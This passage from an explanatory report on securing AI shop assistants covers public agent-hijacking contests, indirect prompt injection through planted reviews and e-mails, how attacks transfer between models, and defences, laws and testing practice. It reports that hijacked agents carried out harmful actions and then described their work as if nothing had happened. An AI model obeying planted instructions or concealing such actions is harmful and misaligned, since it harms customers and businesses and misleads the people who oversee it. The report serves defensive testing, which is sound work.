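Gray Swan has also hosted large public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to break its rules in every way the contest targeted.

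Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, which suggests that a tester who uses only the kitchenware shop's chat box will underestimate the danger. When Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of the best attacks, most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an e-mail or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave a final reply that showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even for Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted.

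A little over 3% of all attempts succeeded in each contest. Models may still have improved between the two, because the second contest used different scenarios and required attackers to hide what they had done. Its participants could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

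Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants didn't run out of them. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A shop that moves to a cheaper model may therefore become vulnerable to attacks that its old model mostly resisted.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped analyse the results, argues that such contests can help companies choose a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Several model developers helped to design the contest and write the paper, and Gray Swan sells red-teaming tools, so they all have an interest in the results. However,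 the contest hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour one.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

The harshest criticism of AI red teaming is that it can be security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them. A company can buy a scan, block the prompts that worked, publish a low attack success rate and leave the e-mail tool as dangerous as before. The evidence on adaptive attacks partly supports this criticism. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that doing well on fixed tests gives "only a false sense of security", and defences with near-zero reported attack success rates were often among the easiest to break.

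One reply is that better testing exposed those weak results. When Google's researchers attacked the new model directly, they discovered that their own fixed test had been misleading. Although no test can prove that a defence is secure, a test that breaks one is often enough reason to change it.

Another reply is that an imperfect defence has some value. The researchers who broke all four filters still consider filters "useful—but limited", because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. Most people who try to trick a shop's chatbot probably won't train a model to do it.

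The criticism is fair when a company treats a test score as proof that its product is safe. It is much weaker when each finding leads to a change, as with the retrained Atlas agent. The kitchenware shop could record what it changed after each serious finding. The criticism would also be fair there if the record contained only blocked phrases and a new line in the system prompt.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

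Ordinary code can limit the damage no matter what the attacker writes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match such controls to what the attacker can do. Against someone who can plant text, they list approved sources, isolation and least privilege (giving each component only the access its job requires). Against someone who can send many messages, they list limits on the number of messages and alerts for unusual patterns.

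Some evidence suggests that the setting a model works in greatly affects how well it resists attacks. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. The two settings differ in more than their restrictions, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap.

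Each of these measures makes a product less useful in some way, which fits the trade-off between flexibility and security that Kim and colleagues describe.

If least privilege restricts the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders, it can't tell someone who received a kettle as a gift when the replacement lid will arrive, so an employee has to answer. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. This protects the account, but the agent can't do anything in it.

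The shop can separate untrusted text from tools by giving reviews to one model and the refund tool to another. If a customer asks, "Other people say the lid leaks, so can I return mine?", the first model can discuss the reviews and the second can handle the return, but neither has the full context for the question. The shop could let the first model pass the second a fixed code, such as "return request", but no free text.

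The shop can also hard-code the steps of a refund and let the model handle only the conversation. An attacker then has fewer decisions to influence, but an unusual case, such as two orders that arrived broken in one parcel, goes to an employee.

Atlas is designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an e-mail. In the shop, asking the customer to confirm would help when a planted review has hijacked the assistant, because the customer is the victim. But a customer who is attacking the shop would confirm the request, so employees also need to approve some refunds.

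Suppose the shop receives 40 refund requests a day and each takes an employee three minutes to check. Checking all of them takes two hours. If only eight are for more than $50, checking just those takes 24 minutes. People who approve requests all day may stop reading them, which is another reason to require approval only for the important ones.

The confirmation screen should take the amount and the recipient from the refund program, not from the assistant's summary. In the 2026 competition, hijacked agents often carried out the harmful action and then described their work as if nothing had happened.

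A cap on automatic refunds makes customers seeking refunds for expensive pans wait for an employee. A rate limit can also annoy honest customers, since someone with a real complaint may send 20 messages about it. The shop should therefore limit refund requests more tightly than ordinary messages.

Filters and warnings can also block legitimate use. Shi and colleagues set one filter so that it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless text, and their best attack still got through more than 90% of the time. If the shop's customers sent 5,000 harmless messages a month, that filter setting would block 50 of them. The researchers also tried a warning that told Gemini not to reveal private information. It worked much better against fixed attacks, but it could stop users from sharing their own details with someone they trust.

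### The refund tool in numbers

Suppose a customer wants refunds for kettles that arrived intact. The refund program checks the order, the date and the amount, but it relies on the assistant to judge whether an item was damaged. At first, each attempt to fool the assistant works 5% of the time. Testing, together with the provider's retraining, brings that down to 0.5%. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success is:

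| Attempts allowed | At 5% per attempt | At 0.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Testing and retraining cut the success rate per attempt from 5% to 0.5%, but an attacker with 1,000 tries would still almost certainly succeed. Limiting the attacker to 10 tries as well would reduce the chance of success to about 5%. With the same limit but no retraining, the chance would be about 40%.

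The independence assumption can make the risk look too high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the second figure would have been 99%. One likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much harder than others. But the shop has only one refund tool, and if that tool is an easy target, its risk is higher than the average. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also succeed more often than the table suggests.

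The limit of 10 fails if the attacker can open more accounts, because 100 accounts with 10 attempts each allow the full 1,000 again. The shop can make this harder by counting attempts per payment card and delivery address as well as per account. Each account also needs a paid order before there is anything to refund. A sudden rise in damage claims across the shop should alert an employee.

A limit on customers' attempts also doesn't protect against a planted review. The attacker posts it once, and every honest customer who asks about the kettle gives it another chance to work. Keeping reviews away from the tools is a better defence against this attack.

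A cap on automatic refunds limits the loss even when the estimated success rate is wrong. Suppose the refund program can automatically pay each account one refund of up to $50. With 100 accounts and 10 attempts each, the attacker could expect about $2,000 at the original success rate and about $245 after the improvement. If someone then finds a message that works every time, the loss rises to $5,000 and can exceed that only if the attacker opens more accounts.

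A daily limit of $300 on all automatic refunds would hold the loss to $300 a day, however many accounts the attacker has. But an attacker, or legitimate refunds for a faulty batch of kettles, could use up that limit by mid-morning. The program should then pass further requests to an employee instead of refusing them, so that honest customers wait longer but still get their money.

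## Who has to test, and when?

The model developer, the chatbot platform and the shop each control part of the assistant, so each can test and fix different things. The shop can cap refunds by itself, but it can't retrain a rented model. If it also rents the chatbot, it can't change the code that labels a customer's review.

| | What it can see | What it can test | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
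| Model developer | The weights, the training data and attacks on many customers | Whether the model follows planted or conflicting instructions | The model's training and built-in filters |
| Chatbot platform | The code that assembles the context, and traffic from all its clients | Role labels, stored conversations, encoding of replies, separation between clients | That code, for all its clients at once |
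| Shop | Its refund rules, its order records and who can write to its knowledge base | The whole assistant, with its real instructions, documents and tools | The system prompt, the sources, the tools' permissions and the refund program |

The planted kettle review worked because the model followed a stranger's instruction, the platform's software put the review in the same context as the tools, and the shop's e-mail tool accepted any address. The shop is responsible for restricting its tool. It is also best placed to find the problem, because only the shop can test all three parts together. A shop that builds its own chatbot on a rented model is also responsible for the platform's row of the table.

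*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), divides testing between "developers", which create or adapt an AI system, and "system operators", which deploy one. A company can be both. Developers have to test what they release, and system operators have to test before deployment, with the developers' support.

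The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires the shop to test before deployment, but only recommends that suppliers provide much of what the shop needs from them, including their test findings, fixed model versions and a preview of changes. A supplier could meet every requirement without sharing its test results. The shop can ask for these things in its contracts, along with permission to run test attacks on its own assistant and a named contact for urgent reports. A small shop may not be able to negotiate with a large model developer, but it can choose a platform that offers these terms.

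### What the law requires

None of these European laws orders an ordinary shop to red-team its chatbot, but data protection law does require it to test its security.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from | Does it reach the shop's assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | 2 August 2025 | Only through the model supplier |
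| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resistance to attack | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not while it only answers questions, looks up orders and pays refunds |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly providers of systems that talk to people or generate content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but it requires no security test |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Regular security tests and repair of flaws | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | Possibly, if the assistant is part of an app or device |
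| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 32 | Anyone who handles personal data | Security suited to the risk, with regular testing | 25 May 2018 | Yes |

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A model developer can therefore comply with Article 55 without testing whether a kettle review can trigger an e-mail.

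The shop may also be renting a smaller model to save money. For providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, none of which is a security test.

Article 15 is closer to the shop's problem but covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs could reasonably include prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. It requires only an "appropriate" level of security. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence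 Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. They intend their analysis to inform the standards and guidelines that will have to fill in the detail.

Those standards are late, which is one reason the Council of the EU gives for changing the timetable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

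The listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An assistant that looks up orders and pays refunds isn't among them. Letting it decide which customers may pay in instalments could count as credit assessment, so the shop should get legal advice before adding that feature. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for user assistance or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

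Under the AI Act, a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. The original provider must then disclose known failure modes and give the company technical access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A shop whose system isn't high-risk has no right to test access under the Act.

The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency duties in Article 50 started on 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. Customers must therefore be told that they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. A chatbot that meets this requirement can still leak customers' addresses.

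The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies put on the EU market, together with any remote service those products need to work. A chat window on an ordinary website generally falls outside it. If the assistant were part of an app for a connected kettle that the shop sold under its own name, the shop could be responsible as the manufacturer. It would then have to test the product regularly, publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws and notify the authorities of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

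The GDPR applies to the shop's assistant from the first version, because customers type names and order problems into the chat box. Article 32 requires a process for regularly testing whether security measures work, and the UK GDPR has the same rule. The article doesn't specify a method or frequency, but a shop that had never checked whether one customer could obtain another's order details would find it hard to argue that it had complied. The shop remains responsible when a platform handles the data on its behalf, though the platform has its own security duties. The testing duty concerns personal data, so it doesn't cover an assistant that pays improper refunds without leaking any.

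### What the voluntary guidance adds

OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks. The 2025 edition of its list for language model applications starts with prompt injection and includes leaked personal data, unencoded output, tools with too much power and unlimited use that increases costs. Its 2026 list for agentic applications adds problems that arise when a model acts over several steps, such as hijacked goals, misused privileges and poisoned memory.

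A tester can use both lists to check that she hasn't missed a whole category. They are too general to serve as a test plan, because prompt injection is a single entry on the first list and the shop's assistant has 28 paths to test for it.

OWASP's guide to red teaming generative AI, published in January 2025, divides the work into tests of the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. The shop can rely partly on its supplier's results for the model and spend its own money on testing the other three.

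NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is also voluntary. It recommends red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection, and regular checks that security measures still work. NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so the shop and its suppliers can use the same names for the flaws they report to each other.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was the basis for the ETSI standard, and the two have almost the same provisions. For the shop, the most relevant requirements are to:

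- rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use
- give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems
- review the risks whenever somebody adds or changes a setting
- log what users and the system do
- publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities
- prepare and test a plan for incidents and recovery.

Both documents recommend independent testers with skills relevant to AI. Both also require developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users. Since prompt injection has no complete fix, the shop would have to warn customers that text in reviews may mislead the assistant. This warning can't replace keeping reviews out of the knowledge base, because a customer who reads a false return address has no easy way to act on it.

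The UK code comes with a guide that includes the example of a small retailer, almost exactly like the kitchenware shop, whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. That guide, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, explains that the meaning of "regularly" depends on risk, from continuous checks for a high-risk system to annual ones for a low-risk system.

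### What to retest after a change

The shop can use its list of four sources and seven sinks to decide how much testing to repeat, with 150 conversations per path, as the tester planned earlier.

| Event | Paths to test | Conversations | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release of the finished assistant | 28 | 4,200 | There are no earlier results |
| New model or model version | 28 | 4,200 | Every path runs through the model |
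| Rewritten system prompt | 28 | 4,200 | The model reads it in every conversation |
| New knowledge source | 7 | 1,050 | Its text may reach every sink |
| New tool that returns no outside text | 4 | 600 | Every source may reach it |
| New tool that also returns outside text | 12 | 1,800 | It is both a source and a sink |

Even small edits to the system prompt need testing, because in the plugin experiments some attacks succeeded more often under stricter prompts. Repeating all 4,200 conversations after each small edit is impractical, so the tester could start with the 12 paths that end in the lookup, refund or e-mail tool and hold 60 conversations on each, 720 in total. If an attack works 5% of the time, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

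Adding a tool also calls for a few tests of the existing paths, because the new tool's description goes into the model's context and may change how the model uses the tools it already had.

Counting paths misses changes that make an existing flaw more expensive. If the shop raises the automatic refund limit from $50 to $500, the model gets the same text and attacks succeed as often as before, but each success can cost ten times as much. The owner doesn't need a new red-team run to see this, but she should reconsider whether to accept the failures she accepted when the limit was $50.

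Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge, such as a model update under the same name or a new batch of hostile reviews. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous compliance checks. For the shop, replaying saved attacks every week would serve much the same purpose. This would only detect known failures that had returned, so a person should still look for new ones at longer intervals.

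### How much testing is enough?

The first version of the assistant can only answer questions from public information. Its builder can test it with a standard scan, check that customers can't forge the conversation, and try to put a script into a reply. Paying an outside specialist for a week would be hard to justify.

Once the assistant can read orders, the test needs two customer accounts and someone who will try to access one from the other. An independent tester starts to be worth the cost at this point, because the people who wrote the access checks tend to test the cases they had in mind.

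If a shop's assistant can pay refunds or send email, the tester should also read the code of those tools, attack the staff console and check that the spending limits work. The shop should rehearse switching off the tools while leaving the chat running. An annual test may be enough for an assistant without such tools, but one that moves money needs a test before each significant change and regular replays of earlier test attacks in between.

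A shop that can't afford this testing can offer an assistant with fewer tools. Leaving out automatic refunds gives an employee more work, but it removes the tool most likely to lose the shop money.

### After an incident

If a customer reports that the assistant gave her a return address that doesn't belong to the shop, the shop should first save the conversation, the retrieved passages and the record of tool calls. If it deletes the review immediately, nobody may be able to work out how the attack succeeded or who else saw the address. The shop can then disconnect the reviews from the assistant, remove any notes saved because of them, and replace any credentials that may have leaked.

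ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state". For a web server this usually means a clean backup, but restoring the assistant also requires saved copies of its earlier system prompt, knowledge base and memory store, and a model version that the provider still offers.

If personal data leaked, the shop has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator under the GDPR as adopted, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. To investigate in that time, the shop needs logs that it was already keeping when the leak happened.

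The tester then tries the attack in the private copy, first without the fix and then with it. If the attack doesn't work without the fix, the copy probably differs from the live system, and blocking the attack with the fix in place wouldn't show that the fix works. She should also try other wordings and other sources, since a false return address can come from an order note as easily as from a review. Afterwards, she adds the attack to the saved collection.

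### Reports from outsiders and the repair record

Outsiders will find some flaws before the shop does. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells them where to send a report, what they may test and how soon they can expect a reply. A bug bounty also pays them for the flaws they find. Under both the UK code and the ETSI standard, the shop and its suppliers have to publish a policy, but neither requires a bounty. For a small shop, an inbox that somebody reads every day is more useful than a bounty. Eurostar had a policy but overlooked the first e-mail about its chatbot.

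In its policy, the shop should offer researchers a way to prove a flaw without opening a real customer's data, such as a pair of test accounts on request. It should also ask them for the date, the full conversation and the number of attempts, because an employee who tries the attack once and sees it fail may wrongly close the report.

Reports of security flaws also go to the wrong company. A researcher sees only the shop's chat window, so she writes to the shop even if the flaw is in the platform's code or the model. The shop needs a contact at each supplier and should follow up, because the platform may blame the model developer, and the model developer may reply that the shop gave the assistant too much power. Both could be partly right. The shop can switch off the tool while the suppliers disagree about who is responsible.

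There is little public data on how often companies repair AI flaws. Of the eight makers of plugins that accepted forged conversations, only one had fixed the flaw when Kaya and colleagues published their study. But its plugin ran on about half of the affected websites, so the repair rate is 12.5% if it counts makers and about 50% if it counts websites.

Repair times vary just as much. Lenovo dealt with its chatbot flaw within 12 days of acknowledging the report, while Google took about seven months to finish fixing the flaw that Varonis found in Dialogflow. Both flaws had a definite fix. A supplier's fix for prompt injection may only block a phrase, so the shop should ask whether it removed a permission, and then repeat the attack in new words.
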